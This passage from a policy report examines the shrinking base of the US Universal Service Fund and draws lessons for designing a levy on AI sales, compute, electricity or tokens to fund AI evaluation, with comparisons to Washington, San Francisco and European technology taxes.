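The contribution factor more than doubled in ten years, from 17.9% for April to June 2016 to 37.0% for the same months of 2026, according to *The Universal Service Fund Contribution Base* (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The figures for 2023 through the third quarter of 2026 come from USAC's *Contribution Factors*. Those for the fourth quarter of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027 come from Neenan's *USF Contribution Factor to Hit 42 Percent in Q4* (2026) and *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027* (2026).

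| Quarter | Contribution factor |
|---|---|
| Q2 2016 | 17.9% |
| Q1 2023 | 32.6% |
| Q2 2023 | 29.0% |
| Q4 2023 | 34.5% |
| Q4 2024 | 35.8% |
| Q4 2025 | 38.1% |
| Q2 2026 | 37.0% |
| Q3 2026 | 38.8% |
| Q4 2026 | 42% |
| Q1 2027 (projected) | 48.3% |

The Congressional Research Service concluded that the factor rose mainly because the base shrank. It found that annual payments were fairly stable from 2016 to 2025, when they came to $8.45 billion. Carriers have reported steadily less revenue from voice calls, which counts toward the base, and more from other services outside it. If the fund needs about $2 billion a quarter, a factor of 17.9% implies a base of about $11 billion. The base in the third quarter of 2026 was less than half that.

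Temporary changes in the need also move the factor. In the third quarter of 2026, the FCC used unspent money to reduce the need by $125 million, and corrections for earlier quarters reduced it by another $149 million. Without these reductions, the factor would have been about 44% on the same base, so the underlying rise to the 48.3% projected for early 2027 is smaller than it appears.

Dine and Panjwani (2025) point out in *Bridging the Gap*, a report for the think tank New America, that the communications industry has kept growing while its revenue has moved to services that the levy does not cover. They cite an FCC estimate that broadband revenue is about seven times the revenue the levy now covers.

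The table below shows what would happen if the fund's need stayed at $2.003 billion a quarter while the base fell by 15% a year. The last column shows what a fixed-rate levy would raise.

| Quarter | Base | Factor needed to raise $2.003bn | Yield if the factor stayed at 38.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2026 | $5.17bn | 38.8% | $2.00bn |
| Q3 2027 | $4.39bn | 45.7% | $1.70bn |
| Q3 2028 | $3.73bn | 53.7% | $1.45bn |

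Each 15% fall in the base raises the factor by almost 18%, because 1 ÷ 0.85 is about 1.18. The rise in percentage points also grows each year, from 6.9 in the first year to 8.0 in the second.

A fall of 15% a year is about twice the average pace since 2016 but close to the recent pace. USAC projected that the fund would need $2.25 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025. With a factor of 38.1%, that implies a base of about $5.9 billion. The base then shrank by around an eighth in nine months. The estimate is rough because the FCC slightly adjusted USAC's projections before setting the factor.

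A factor near 50% is a poor measure of what households pay because it applies to only part of a phone bill. Dine and Panjwani report that the fund's cost per household, adjusted for inflation, has fallen since 2012. They are more concerned about how unevenly the levy falls on companies. A small phone company that earns most of its revenue from calls pays a far larger share of its total sales than a national mobile carrier that earns much of its revenue from data.

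### How the levy speeds up the erosion

People would have moved from phone calls to internet services even without the levy. WhatsApp messages have replaced texts, and video calls have replaced long-distance and conference calls. But the levy gives carriers and customers an extra reason to move, and that reason grows as the rate rises.

A carrier can reduce what it owes by bundling services. Suppose it sells phone service and broadband together for $80 a month. At a factor of 38.8%, it owes $7.76 if it attributes $20 of the price to interstate calls, but only $3.88 if it attributes $10, although the customer pays the same price for the same services. Attributing $10 less to interstate calls would have saved the carrier $1.79 in 2016 and would save it $4.83 at the factor projected for early 2027.

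Legal classification can exclude whole services from the base. US law separates "telecommunications", which means carrying a customer's data unchanged, from "information services", which do more with it. Only providers of telecommunications must contribute. The FCC has tried several times to classify broadband as telecommunications, but a court struck down the latest attempt. Two companies competing for the same customer can therefore owe very different amounts, depending on how the law classifies their products.

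Carriers also pass the levy on to customers. About 82% of contributors add it to bills as a separate charge, according to Dine and Panjwani. The FCC allows this if the charge doesn't exceed the contribution factor. A $10 interstate service costs $13.88 with a 38.8% surcharge and $14.83 with a 48.3% surcharge, an increase of about 7%. If we assume that customers buy 0.5% less for each 1% rise in price, the base falls by 3.4%. The factor then has to rise to about 50% to raise the same amount, and the higher price reduces purchases a little more.

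High rates can also cause problems with rules that worked when rates were low. To protect companies that mostly sell international calls, the FCC charges a carrier only on its interstate revenue if that is less than 12% of its combined interstate and international revenue. But a carrier with $12 million of interstate revenue and $88 million of international revenue just misses the cutoff, so it pays on both and owes about $28 million, more than twice its interstate revenue. The FCC acknowledges the problem in its notice, but its only remedy is to let the carrier ask for an exemption.

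### Why the base stayed narrow

In 2001 the FCC recognized that it needed to rethink the levy. Dine and Panjwani report that it opened further inquiries in 2002, 2006 and 2012, and referred the matter to a joint board of federal and state regulators in 2014, but none of these steps led to a full reform. In 2006 the FCC added internet phone companies and updated the formula for mobile carriers. It meant these changes to be temporary, but they brought in enough money to make a permanent solution less urgent.

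Legal doubt was another obstacle. The Communications Act lets the FCC charge other providers of interstate telecommunications if the public interest requires it, and a court upheld the charge on internet phone companies in 2007. The Congressional Research Service says the FCC might be able to use the same power for broadband. But the 2007 court deferred to the FCC's reading of the law, which courts no longer have to do. The FCC's authority over online services is weaker still, because it might have to show that each type of service includes telecommunications as a component.

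Charging broadband is also politically difficult because everyone with a subscription would see a new charge, while the lower phone surcharge would be easier to miss. In 2024 the FCC's then chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, warned that charging broadband would raise household internet bills. Members of Congress formed a working group on the fund in 2023 and revived it in 2025. The group was still approaching a first discussion draft in October 2026, according to Neenan's *USF Working Group ‘Getting Closer and Closer’ to Discussion Draft* (2026).

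The next month, the Fox News article *Americans could face $100 hike in internet bills* (Miller, 2026) reported that a draft by two of the group's senators, not yet filed, would charge homes and businesses for their broadband connections and add up to $100 to internet bills. The draft reportedly had no cap on the fund's spending. The fund costs roughly $60 a year per US household, so the $100 is presumably an annual figure. One of the senators, Deb Fischer, dismissed the report as gossip meant to undermine reform.

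### Four ways to repair it

The simplest fix is to charge broadband revenue too. The same companies already report to USAC, and broadband sales are large and stable. Adding revenue worth seven times the current base would cut the factor from 38.8% to about 5%, if nothing else changed. Companies would also gain much less by attributing the price of a bundle to broadband.

Opponents reply that a fund meant to help people get online should not make internet access more expensive. Westling (2026), in *A Floppy-Disk Fund for a Broadband World*, adds that a household earning $20,000 would pay the same surcharge as one earning $2 million for the same service. Dine and Panjwani accept that affordability is a concern but cite other studies that predict small charges and little effect on subscriber numbers. They suggest exempting low-income households from the surcharge. That would address much of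 Westling's objection while shrinking the base only slightly, though carriers would need a reliable way to identify those households.

Some carriers want online services to contribute too, because video platforms, advertisers and cloud companies earn large sums over networks that others build. The online companies reply that they already pay for their own network equipment, and that their revenue may be too unpredictable to support a fund. By October 2026, policymakers were also considering contributions from the largest data center operators, according to *USF Reform Could Put Hyperscalers, Data Centers on the Hook* (Keith, 2026).

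The stronger objection is that nobody knows which services the charge should cover. Almost every business buys cloud services, so a charge on them would work much like a general sales tax. A charge on selected online services would give companies new reasons to relabel their revenue. Dine and Panjwani doubt that any levy on particular lines of revenue can permanently avoid this problem.

Paying for the programs out of general taxation would avoid the problem of definition, because all taxpayers would contribute. Congress would also review the spending more often. But the programs would have to compete for money every year. The Affordable Connectivity Program, which helped low-income households pay for broadband, had wide support but ended in 2024 when Congress did not renew its funding. Rural phone companies plan their networks over many years, so uncertainty about future subsidies could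 lead them to delay investment even in years when Congress provided full funding.

Congress could also use the proceeds of spectrum auctions, in which the government sells licenses to use radio frequencies. This would add nothing to phone bills. However, an auction can take several years to produce money, and the amounts vary widely. The proceeds could fill a reserve or pay for a one-time project, but they are a poor way to fund a monthly discount.

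Westling wants the FCC to cut spending before it looks for more revenue. He points to subsidies that help keep old copper networks in use, and to a separate $42.5 billion federal program that is already building broadband networks. *Prominent Republicans Continue to Question USF's Future without Reforms* (Hearn, 2026) reports a similar view from Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a former chair of the House committee responsible for telecommunications. Cuts may be worth making for other reasons, but they would only delay the increase in the rate. If the base is shrinking by 15% a year, a 10% cut in spending would delay it by about eight months. Westling also accepts that cuts alone won't fix the funding.

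### Two court cases with different results

Opponents have also challenged the levy in court. Consumers' Research, a nonprofit advocacy group, argued that Congress had unconstitutionally handed its power to raise money to the FCC, which had then handed it to a private company. The full US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit agreed, 9–7, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling, 6–3, in June 2025.

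Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion relied partly on the word "sufficient" in the Communications Act, which requires the FCC to collect enough to support the programs. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Preserves Federal Universal Service Program* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the Court read this as both a minimum and a maximum, so the FCC may not collect more than the programs need. SCOTUSblog reports that Kagan accepted that this word was not enough by itself, and the Court also relied on the Act's principles for what the programs should do. Congress could let a regulator set the rate without fixing a percentage itself because it had limited what the money was for.

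The Court also allowed the FCC to use USAC, because USAC gives advice and handles administration while the FCC makes the decisions. But in October 2026, a three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit held in *Consumers’ Research v. Federal Communications Commission* (Clement, 2026) that the FCC had no authority to create USAC in the first place. Under the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, an agency needs specific permission from Congress to set up a corporation to act on its behalf. The FCC argued, among other things, that Congress had approved of USAC by using it for two temporary pandemic programs, but the panel disagreed.

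The FCC's close control over USAC helped the agency at the Supreme Court by showing that a private company was not exercising government power. In the Fifth Circuit, that control hurt the agency because it helped to show that USAC was an arm of the FCC and so needed permission from Congress. Miner (2026), in *What the Fifth Circuit’s USAC Ruling Does, and What It Does Not*, credits this observation to Kevin Taglang of the Benton Institute.

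The ruling's direct effect is small. It cancels one contribution factor, the 38.1% for the fourth quarter of 2025, and sends the matter back to the FCC. Miner, who runs technology for a school district, notes that the court did not order refunds or tell USAC to stop paying subsidies. The court also did not decide whether Congress gave the FCC too much freedom to fund "advanced" services for schools, libraries and health care providers, a question the Supreme Court had also set aside.

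The reasoning could do much more damage if it applies to later quarters, and Lide and Stokes (2026), in *Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC Lacked Authority to Create USAC*, see no reason why it would not. Consumers' Research has challenged every factor since the Supreme Court's decision. In *If at First You Don’t Succeed* (2026), the law firm Wiley calls the ruling an existential threat to USAC and the fund.

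On 30 November 2026 the FCC asked all 17 judges of the Fifth Circuit to rehear the case. Consumer groups and NTCA, which represents rural broadband companies, also sought to overturn the ruling. The ruling was due to take effect the following week, which the FCC warned could disrupt the fund immediately, according to Neenan's *FCC, Others Appeal Fifth Circuit Ruling Against USF Administrator* (2026). Carriers still owe their contributions in the meantime.

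### Defining AI sales in law

An AI levy could start at a much lower rate. Anthropic and OpenAI have combined annualized revenue of about $131 billion, so a levy of 0.15% would raise about $200 million, enough for a large national evaluator. If half of the sales escaped the levy, the rate would have to double to 0.3%, which would still give firms little reason to reorganize their business. Raising $20 billion for displaced workers would take a rate of about 15%, or 30% if half of the sales escaped. At those rates, an AI levy would have the Universal Service Fund's problems almost from the start.

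The law should define the base by what the customer gets. A levy on "tokens sold through a programming interface" would be easy to administer today, because AI companies already bill that way. But it would miss monthly subscriptions and AI agents that charge for each completed task, and companies could switch to those prices as easily as phone customers switched to internet calls. A levy on "payment for the use of an AI model, however delivered or priced" would cover all three. (Digital services taxes, which charge some technology firms on their sales, face similar problems of definition.)

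The law needs a rule from the start for how much of a bundle's price counts as AI revenue. Suppose a company sells office software for $20 a month, an AI assistant for $20, and the two together for $30. If the bundle's price is divided in proportion to the separate prices, $15 counts as AI revenue. Without a rule, the company could describe the assistant as a free feature and owe nothing. The law also needs a fallback for AI that nobody sells separately, such as dividing the price based on what each part costs to provide.

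A charge on AI sales could also miss Google's use of its Gemini models in its own products, since that use may not involve a sale. The law could treat it as a sale at the price outside customers pay. That would be fairer to competitors that sell their models, but Google would have to measure its internal use and the tax authority would have to check it.

A very broad definition, covering every product that contains some AI, would extend the levy to most software. It might also charge the same work several times, once when a developer sold access to its model and again when other companies resold the results. Charging only the developer's sale would avoid both problems and keep the number of payers small. For sales through cloud marketplaces, the law should make either the developer or the marketplace pay, but not both.

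Any definition of the revenue base will eventually become outdated, and the FCC's experience shows that a regulator may not widen the base even when it has the power to. A better law would require a review every two or three years, or sooner if the rate rose by more than a quarter or the base fell by more than a tenth in a year. It would also state which kinds of revenue the regulator could add, so that a change did not depend on how a court interpreted an old category.

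The FCC's practice of setting the rate to match an approved budget is worth copying for an AI evaluator, because the evaluator needs a steady income. The rate should have a legal maximum. If the rate reaches it, a reserve should cover the evaluator's costs while the legislature decides what to do. The revenue base should exclude money that companies collect from customers to cover the levy, so that they do not pay twice.

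The law should also list the permitted uses of the money, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, which would give a court clearer limits than the broad term "AI safety" alone. If a separate body will collect the levy or run the programs, the legislature should create it by name or expressly authorize the regulator to create it. The legislature could also name the tax authority as a substitute collector, so that a successful legal challenge to the new body would not stop the evaluator's funding.

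## Charging the sales of technology firms

A gross receipts tax takes a percentage of everything a business receives from its customers, without subtracting costs. AI developers would owe it even if they employed few people and made no profit. Washington State, San Francisco and several European countries have taxed technology companies' sales. These taxes raised money, but Washington's ended up covering a supermarket too, San Francisco's gave employers a reason to move staff away, and Europe's led the United States to threaten tariffs.

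### What a sales levy catches

A 1% levy on Anthropic's sales would have raised $170 million in the third quarter of 2026, when the company made an operating loss. Ramzanali (2026) notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable.

Firms would owe the levy even when they make little or no profit, which is also its main drawback. It would have made Anthropic's loss 30% larger, unless the company raised its prices. It would also take a large share of profit from sellers with thin margins. GrowSF's *CEO Tax Doesn't Tax CEOs*, a campaign group's case against a San Francisco tax measure, cites an average net margin of 1.6% for food retailers in 2023. A 1% levy on sales would take more than 60% of a grocer's profit at that margin if the grocer couldn't raise prices, but only about 3% of the profit of a software company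 with a 30% margin. Some AI businesses have thin margins too. A company that resells access to another firm's model and keeps 5% of the price would lose a fifth of its profit.

### Tax on tax

A gross receipts tax also taxes the same value several times as goods and services pass between firms, an effect economists call cascading or pyramiding. Suppose a chip maker sells chips to a cloud provider, which rents computing to a model developer, which sells model access to an application maker. For every $100 the application earns, the chips used up cost $30, the cloud provider adds $20 of value, the model developer adds $30 and the application maker adds $20.

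The table shows what happens if each firm owes 1% of its sales and raises its price just enough to keep the same amount for itself.

| Stage | Price without the levy | Price with the levy | Levy owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | $30.00 | $30.30 | $0.30 |
| Cloud provider | $50.00 | $50.81 | $0.51 |
| Model developer | $80.00 | $81.63 | $0.82 |
| Application | $100.00 | $102.65 | $1.03 |

The four firms pay about $2.65 in total, so a 1% levy raises the final price by 2.65%. If one company did all four jobs, it would make a single sale and owe $1.01. The levy therefore favors companies such as Google, which designs its own chips, runs its own cloud, trains its own models and sells applications that use them. A start-up that buys from three suppliers bears more than twice the charge on the same product.

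A value-added tax avoids charging the chain repeatedly by letting each firm subtract the tax its suppliers charged. At 1%, the chip maker would pay 30 cents, the cloud provider 20, the developer 30 and the application 20, or $1 in all. A levy on the developer's sales alone would also avoid repeated charges, and would raise about 81 cents.

That simpler levy would still charge businesses that use AI to make something else. In an article for Brookings, Korinek and Lockwood advise governments to distinguish AI services for final users from AI that serves as productive investment. A levy on a chatbot subscription taxes consumption, but the same levy on a drug company's use of a model makes research more expensive and may lead the company to use less AI.

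### Washington's surcharge on large technology groups

Since April 2020, Washington State has imposed a surcharge on large technology groups, on top of its ordinary gross receipts tax, to help pay for colleges, student aid and workforce training. According to the Washington Department of Revenue's *Select advanced computing businesses*, a corporate group owes the surcharge if it had worldwide revenue of more than $25 billion in the previous calendar year and at least one member does "advanced computing". The term covers developing software or hardware, providing cloud services, and running an online marketplace, search engine or social network.

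The surcharge applies to the group's Washington income from services and certain other activities. Until the end of 2025 the rate was 1.22%, and no group paid more than $9 million a year. In January 2026 the rate rose to 7.5% and the cap to $75 million. A group reaches the new cap at $1 billion of this income, so a group with $10 billion also pays $75 million, an effective rate of 0.75%.

Makings (2026) reports in *Who pays the advanced computing surcharge?* that the surcharge raised $84 million in fiscal 2025. The state estimated that the higher rate and cap would add $394 million in fiscal 2027. The surcharge has very few payers. Their number fell from 80 in 2020 to 50 in 2025, and three of those 50 reached the old cap.

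The payers in 2024 included some that most people would not call technology companies, such as at least one supermarket, an automobile wholesaler, a promoter of live events and seven television broadcasters. A single affiliate that develops software makes its whole group subject to the surcharge, which then covers all the group's service income in the state. The 23 payers in the information sector contributed $31.7 million in 2024, a little under half the total. In 2026 the legislature exempted insurers that already pay a tax on premiums, backdated the exemption to 2022, and lowered the cap for groups that earn at least half their income from premiums.

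For AI, the threshold is a bigger problem than the supermarket. Anthropic's 2025 sales were far below $25 billion, so it cannot owe the surcharge until 2027, even though it booked about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Washington also treats many sales of remotely accessed software as retail sales, which the surcharge does not cover, so some AI subscriptions may still be exempt.

Microsoft was a key supporter of the original law, the Lewiston Tribune (2025) reported. But TechNet, a trade group whose members include Amazon and Meta, opposed a later bill to remove the cap, complaining that lawmakers had not consulted the companies that would pay. The legislature kept a cap but raised it more than eightfold. The new revenue may not all add to education funding. Makings (2025) argued in *New WEIA revenues would be used to supplant other funds* that it would replace other state funding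 for colleges, much as the UK Treasury keeps part of the apprenticeship levy.

### San Francisco's move away from payroll

San Francisco used to tax businesses on their local payroll, including some stock pay. This encouraged start-ups to leave (Fortune, 2016), so in 2011 the city exempted some stock pay and gave a tax break to Twitter and other companies that moved to a run-down part of downtown. In 2012 it decided to tax gross receipts instead. The city phased in the new tax from 2014 and ended the last of the payroll tax after 2020.

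The switch did not remove payroll from the calculation. A company that sells worldwide from San Francisco needs a rule for how much of its sales the city can charge, and for many technology companies that rule relied heavily on where their employees worked. Proposition M, which voters approved in 2024, reduced the weight of payroll:

San Francisco receipts = 75% × local sales + 25% × (worldwide sales × San Francisco's share of payroll)

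The San Francisco Controller's Office's *Raising the Overpaid Executive Gross Receipts Tax / Reducing Business Taxes* (2026) applies the formula to a hypothetical technology company with worldwide sales of $30 billion, local sales of $30 million and 40% of its payroll in the city. The sales part comes to $22.5 million and the payroll part to $3 billion, so the city can tax $3.02 billion of the company's sales. Under the previous formula, which gave the two parts equal weight, it could have taxed $6.02 billion.

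Having few employees does not reduce a firm's tax bill, because the formula uses the share of the firm's payroll that is in the city, not the size of the payroll. If an AI developer doubles its sales without hiring anyone, the part of its receipts that depends on worldwide sales doubles too. Under the old payroll tax, its bill would not have changed.

But the imaginary company could avoid nearly all the charge by moving its staff out of San Francisco. If it moved every job, its chargeable receipts would fall by 99.3%, even with Proposition M's lower weight on payroll. Moving costs less for a firm with a few thousand employees than for one with 50,000. Among information companies that filed returns throughout the period, the average share of payroll in San Francisco fell from 44% in 2018 to 11% in 2025, though remote work explains some of the fall. The City and County of San Francisco's *Proposition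 M (2024)* (2025) estimates that lower payroll shares in three industries cost the city $485 million of tax in 2021.

Some nearby cities also charge much less. Before Proposition M, according to the same presentation, a technology company with $30 billion of sales and 10,000 local employees would have owed $39.9 million in San Francisco, $2.0 million in Mountain View and $171,000 in San Jose. It would have owed more in Oakland, $66.0 million. The Bay Area Council, a business group, estimates that a payment processing company would owe about $60.5 million a year in San Francisco and $5.1 million in Seattle.

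Despite this, the tax is bringing in more money. The *FY 2026-27 and FY 2027-28 Revenue Letter* (2026) from the San Francisco Controller's Office forecasts $1,572 million in business taxes for the city's general fund in 2026–27, up 38% from the previous year's budget. Among companies that had filed their 2025 returns, worldwide sales rose by more than 30% and San Francisco sales by more than 10%. A change in filing dates also moved some revenue into 2026–27, so the office expects a 6% fall in 2027–28.

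Technology employment shrank over roughly the same period. San Francisco lost 17,900 technology jobs in 2023–25, while Bay Area venture capital totaled $405.5 billion, according to *AI’s Role in San Francisco’s Economic Recovery* (Egan, 2026). In the 2011–13 boom, the city gained 19,800 technology jobs, while venture capital totaled about $65 billion. Egan, the city's chief economist, describes AI companies as much leaner and more dependent on capital than earlier technology firms. The city's forecast does not separate AI firms from others, so it can't show how much tax they pay, but a tax on gross receipts should do better than one on payroll when sales rise and employment falls.

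A tax on sales does not apply to venture capital, though. Mission Local (2026) reported that about 2,500 San Francisco AI start-ups received close to $190 billion in 2025. A start-up can spend much of its funding on computing while owing the city almost nothing, particularly since Proposition M exempts most businesses with less than $5 million of San Francisco receipts.

The tax is also expensive to defend. The city holds $389 million in reserve for claims by businesses that dispute their bills, and it settled large cases with General Motors, Airbnb and Microsoft in 2025–26. The city also relies on a few big payers. The five largest owed 24% of all business taxes in 2022, up from 7% ten years earlier.

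### Digital services taxes in Europe

Digital services taxes (DSTs) charge large internet companies on revenue from users in a country, even if the companies book their profits elsewhere. The UK has taxed the revenue of search engines, social media and online marketplaces at 2% since April 2020. The tax applies to groups with more than £500 million of worldwide revenue from these services and more than £25 million from UK users, and exempts the first £25 million from UK users. France has charged 3% on online advertising and marketplaces since 2019. Italy and Spain also charge 3%, and Austria charges 5% on online advertising only.

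The UK tax raised about £800 million in 2024–25, more than twice what it raised for its first year. Spain's government expected €968 million from its tax in 2021 but collected €166 million, partly because one quarter's payments fell due the following year.

Several companies responded by charging their customers more. Amazon increased its fees to British sellers by 2% in September 2020, so a £15 fee on a £100 item became £15.30. It had already raised its French fees by 3%. Google added 2% to the cost of advertisements shown in the UK and 5% in Austria. Sellers and advertisers may not have borne the full cost of these increases, since a seller can raise its own prices and a platform can give larger discounts elsewhere. Still, the increases suggest that a tax on a dominant company's sales can reach small businesses within months. The UK tax also excluded Amazon's sales of its own goods, so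 it raised costs for independent sellers but not for Amazon when it competed with them.

Under the UK's relief for low margins, companies can choose to pay a rate of 0.8 times their operating margin on chargeable revenue instead of 2%. A company with a 1% margin therefore pays 0.8%, and one that makes a loss pays nothing. In an AI levy, the same relief would protect a struggling AI reseller, but it would also exempt a large AI developer that was losing money, which is the type of company a sales levy is meant to reach.

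The US government has long objected that these taxes single out American companies. In 2020 the US Trade Representative announced a 25% tariff on about $1.3 billion of French goods, including cosmetics and handbags, but suspended it before it took effect. In 2021 the US approved tariffs on goods from six other countries, including the UK, and suspended those too while governments negotiated a global agreement on taxing multinationals. The European governments promised to withdraw their DSTs once the part of the agreement on taxing rights came into force, but it never did.

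President Trump revived the threat in February 2025. Canada abandoned its 3% DST on 29 June that year, shortly before the first payments were due and two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. India had already abolished its 6% charge on online advertising. In August 2025 Trump threatened countries that kept such taxes with tariffs and limits on exports of American chips. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that emergency powers did not allow the president to impose tariffs. The Trade Representative then named digital services taxes as a possible subject of investigations under a different trade law.

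This precedent is awkward for any government outside the United States that wants to charge AI sales, though it is not a problem for a US federal levy. Most of the largest developers are American, so a high revenue threshold would catch mainly American firms. A country that relies on American chips and models also has more to lose than handbag exports. A lower threshold that also included domestic and Chinese developers would make the charge easier to defend, though Washington might still reject it.

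### Choices in the design

**Worldwide or local sales.** Worldwide sales are a sensible measure of a company's size but a poor base for a national levy. If ten countries each charged 1% of the same company's worldwide sales, it would owe 10%. Charging only sales to local customers avoids this and gives the company no reason to move its staff. It also reaches firms with no local office. San Francisco counts a company as doing business in the city once its local sales pass $500,000, according to PwC's *San Francisco voters approve significant changes to business taxes*. The law also needs a way to locate customers. A billing address is easy to check but may not show where the AI is used, since a multinational can buy it through a subsidiary in one country and use it in many others.

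A threshold exempts small firms and reduces the number of returns officials must check. But if crossing it triggers the full tax, as in Washington, an extra dollar of revenue can be very expensive. A company with $500 million of Washington service income owes nothing if its worldwide sales were exactly $25 billion, but $37.5 million if they were slightly higher. An allowance works better because the company pays only on sales above the threshold. AI developers grow so fast that the law should also apply the threshold to revenue from the latest four quarters, not the previous calendar year.

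**Sales between affiliates.** The law should add up a group's revenue so that the group can't avoid the charge by splitting into companies below the threshold, and it should ignore sales within the group so that the group doesn't pay twice. It also has to define a group, which Washington State does by requiring control of more than 50%. Amazon and Google are investors in Anthropic but do not control it, so under that definition their sales of computing to Anthropic would count as sales to an outside customer.

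A group rule can cause disputes if the formula uses payroll. General Motors sued San Francisco in 2023 over a bill of about $108 million. It argued that the city had used the employees of Cruise, GM's self-driving subsidiary, to tax a share of GM's worldwide car sales.

**AI with no separate price.** Washington charges all of a group's service income, whether or not it relates to computing, so it doesn't have to divide up a product's price. This is why the supermarket had to pay. A narrower levy would charge only the developer's sale. If an accounting program uses Claude, the levy would apply to what the program's maker pays Anthropic. A company such as Meta, which uses its own models to choose advertisements, makes no such sale, so the law would need an estimated price, as it would for Google's internal use of Gemini.

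### Proposals to charge AI revenue

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in an interview with Axios in May 2025 that perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of an AI model should go to the government for redistribution. He called this a "token tax", but it is a sales levy because it takes a percentage of revenue. It would raise about $3.9 billion a year on Anthropic's and OpenAI's latest annualized revenues, enough to support nearly 200,000 displaced workers at $20,000 each. It would have cost Anthropic $510 million in the third quarter of 2026, almost as much as its operating loss.

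Amodei has not turned the idea into a detailed proposal. In January 2026 he wrote that extreme inequality caused by AI would "justify a more robust tax policy", as quoted in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026).

Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (February 2026) reported that Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, was planning a "progressive non-deductible excise tax" on AI companies' revenue. "Progressive" implies a higher rate for companies with larger sales. "Non-deductible" means that a company could not subtract the tax from its taxable profit. At the 21% federal corporate tax rate, a deductible tax of $100 costs a profitable company $79, while a non-deductible one costs the full $100. The money would pay for retraining, living stipends and health benefits, and help state and local governments employ displaced workers. The article gave no rate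 for the tax, and there is no sign that Schatz has introduced the bill since.

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, first spoke of a "contribution" from AI companies and told Bloomberg Tax that it might be a tax (*Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*). In September 2026 he introduced a bill to tax AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies (Bramwell, 2026, *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*). The proceeds would fund worker programs and higher unemployment benefits. A House bill, H.R. 10044, would tax tokens or revenue.

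Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, proposed a gross receipts tax on operators of US data centers in August 2026. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Wyden wanted to give priority to people harmed by AI's economic effects and planned to release a draft bill in the fall. In the supply chain above, the tax would fall on the cloud provider, before the developer had sold anything. An AI company could avoid it by renting computing abroad, even if all its customers were American.

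Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, objects that taxing AI would slow American development and send it elsewhere. This objection is stronger against Wyden's tax base than against a levy on sales to American customers, because a Chinese developer would owe that levy on the same terms. The levy would still leave an American developer with less money to invest, particularly if it could not raise its prices. But another Republican, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, told Roll Call that the push to tax AI companies was "not bad".

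Analysts at the Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favors lower and simpler taxes, argue that taxing profits would share AI's gains better. A profit tax would spare low-margin sellers and avoid tax on tax, but it would raise nothing from a developer with no taxable profit. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon, writing for Brookings, expect a specific AI tax to slow adoption without raising enough to deal with the national debt. They may well be right, but a fund for evaluation needs hundreds of millions of dollars, not trillions. Their other criticism, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, is harder to answer: lawmakers have started choosing taxes before deciding what the taxes are for. A tax's purpose determines its rate, and tax on tax does far more damage at 15% than at 0.15%.

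## Charging compute, electricity or tokens

A levy can also apply to chips, the electricity they use, the calculations they perform, or the tokens (small units of text or other data) that a model reads and writes. These quantities grow as people use more AI, even if its developers employ few people. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites an estimate that the total computing power devoted to the most advanced models doubles every six months. But AI prices are falling so quickly that a fixed charge per token could exceed the token's price within two years. Companies can also avoid some of these levies by running free models on their own machines.

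### Five places to measure

**Chips.** A handful of companies design nearly all advanced AI chips, so their sales records and customs declarations would give a tax authority most of the information it needed. Ramzanali lists a tax on computer equipment and a tariff or export fee on AI chips among the options. A chip levy would reach companies that buy chips to run models on their own premises, which most other levies would miss. But a 2% levy on a $30,000 chip raises $600 only once, even though the chip may run for five years. Revenue would therefore rise and fall with data center construction. The levy would also miss chips already in use and chips that American companies install abroad. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which argues for research on token taxes, cites an earlier proposal for an international registry of advanced chips, which would help officials track chips after their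 first sale.

**Electricity.** A large data center's power use is hard to hide. The utility meters it, and the law can require a data center that generates its own power to install a meter. The meter doesn't show whether the electricity went to an AI model, a bank's payment system or a video service, so a simple electricity levy would charge them all. A company can't move a data center it has already built, but it can avoid the levy by building the next one in another country. A server room with a few hundred chips would fall below any sensible threshold for the levy, even though it can run a capable model for thousands of employees.

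**Chip-hours.** A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. Cloud companies record chip-hours for billing. Irwin and colleagues note that the largest ones already log how much computing their customers use and whether it is for training a model or running one. A company that owns its chips has no billing records for them, so officials would have to rely on its internal logs. A chip-hour also isn't a fixed amount of computing, because a new chip does several times as much work in an hour as an old one. And a developer that rents chips at home one month can rent them abroad the next, even if all its customers stay where they are.

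**Training operations.** Training is the process of building a model from data. Regulators already use the number of operations involved as a rough guide to a model's capability:

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of full speed achieved × seconds

If a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and they run at 40% of full speed for 90 days, they perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. That is 30 times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks. The developer knows all the numbers in this calculation, and a cloud company that rents out the chips knows enough to check them. If the developer trains on its own chips, nobody else has a record. Training is also easy to move abroad, because the finished model is a set of files that can be used to serve customers anywhere. A levy on training would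 cost the developer of a failed model as much as the developer of a popular one that took the same number of operations to train.

**Tokens.** Developers count tokens to bill customers, and the customers have the invoices. A levy on tokens sold to customers in a country applies no matter where the chips are, so developers can't avoid it by moving a data center.

The main gap in a token levy is open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them. A company can download one and process billions of tokens without buying any. A levy on chip-hours would still reach the company if it rents its machines, but if it owns them, only a levy on chips or electricity would reach it, and the electricity levy would apply only above the threshold.

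### A fixed sum or a percentage

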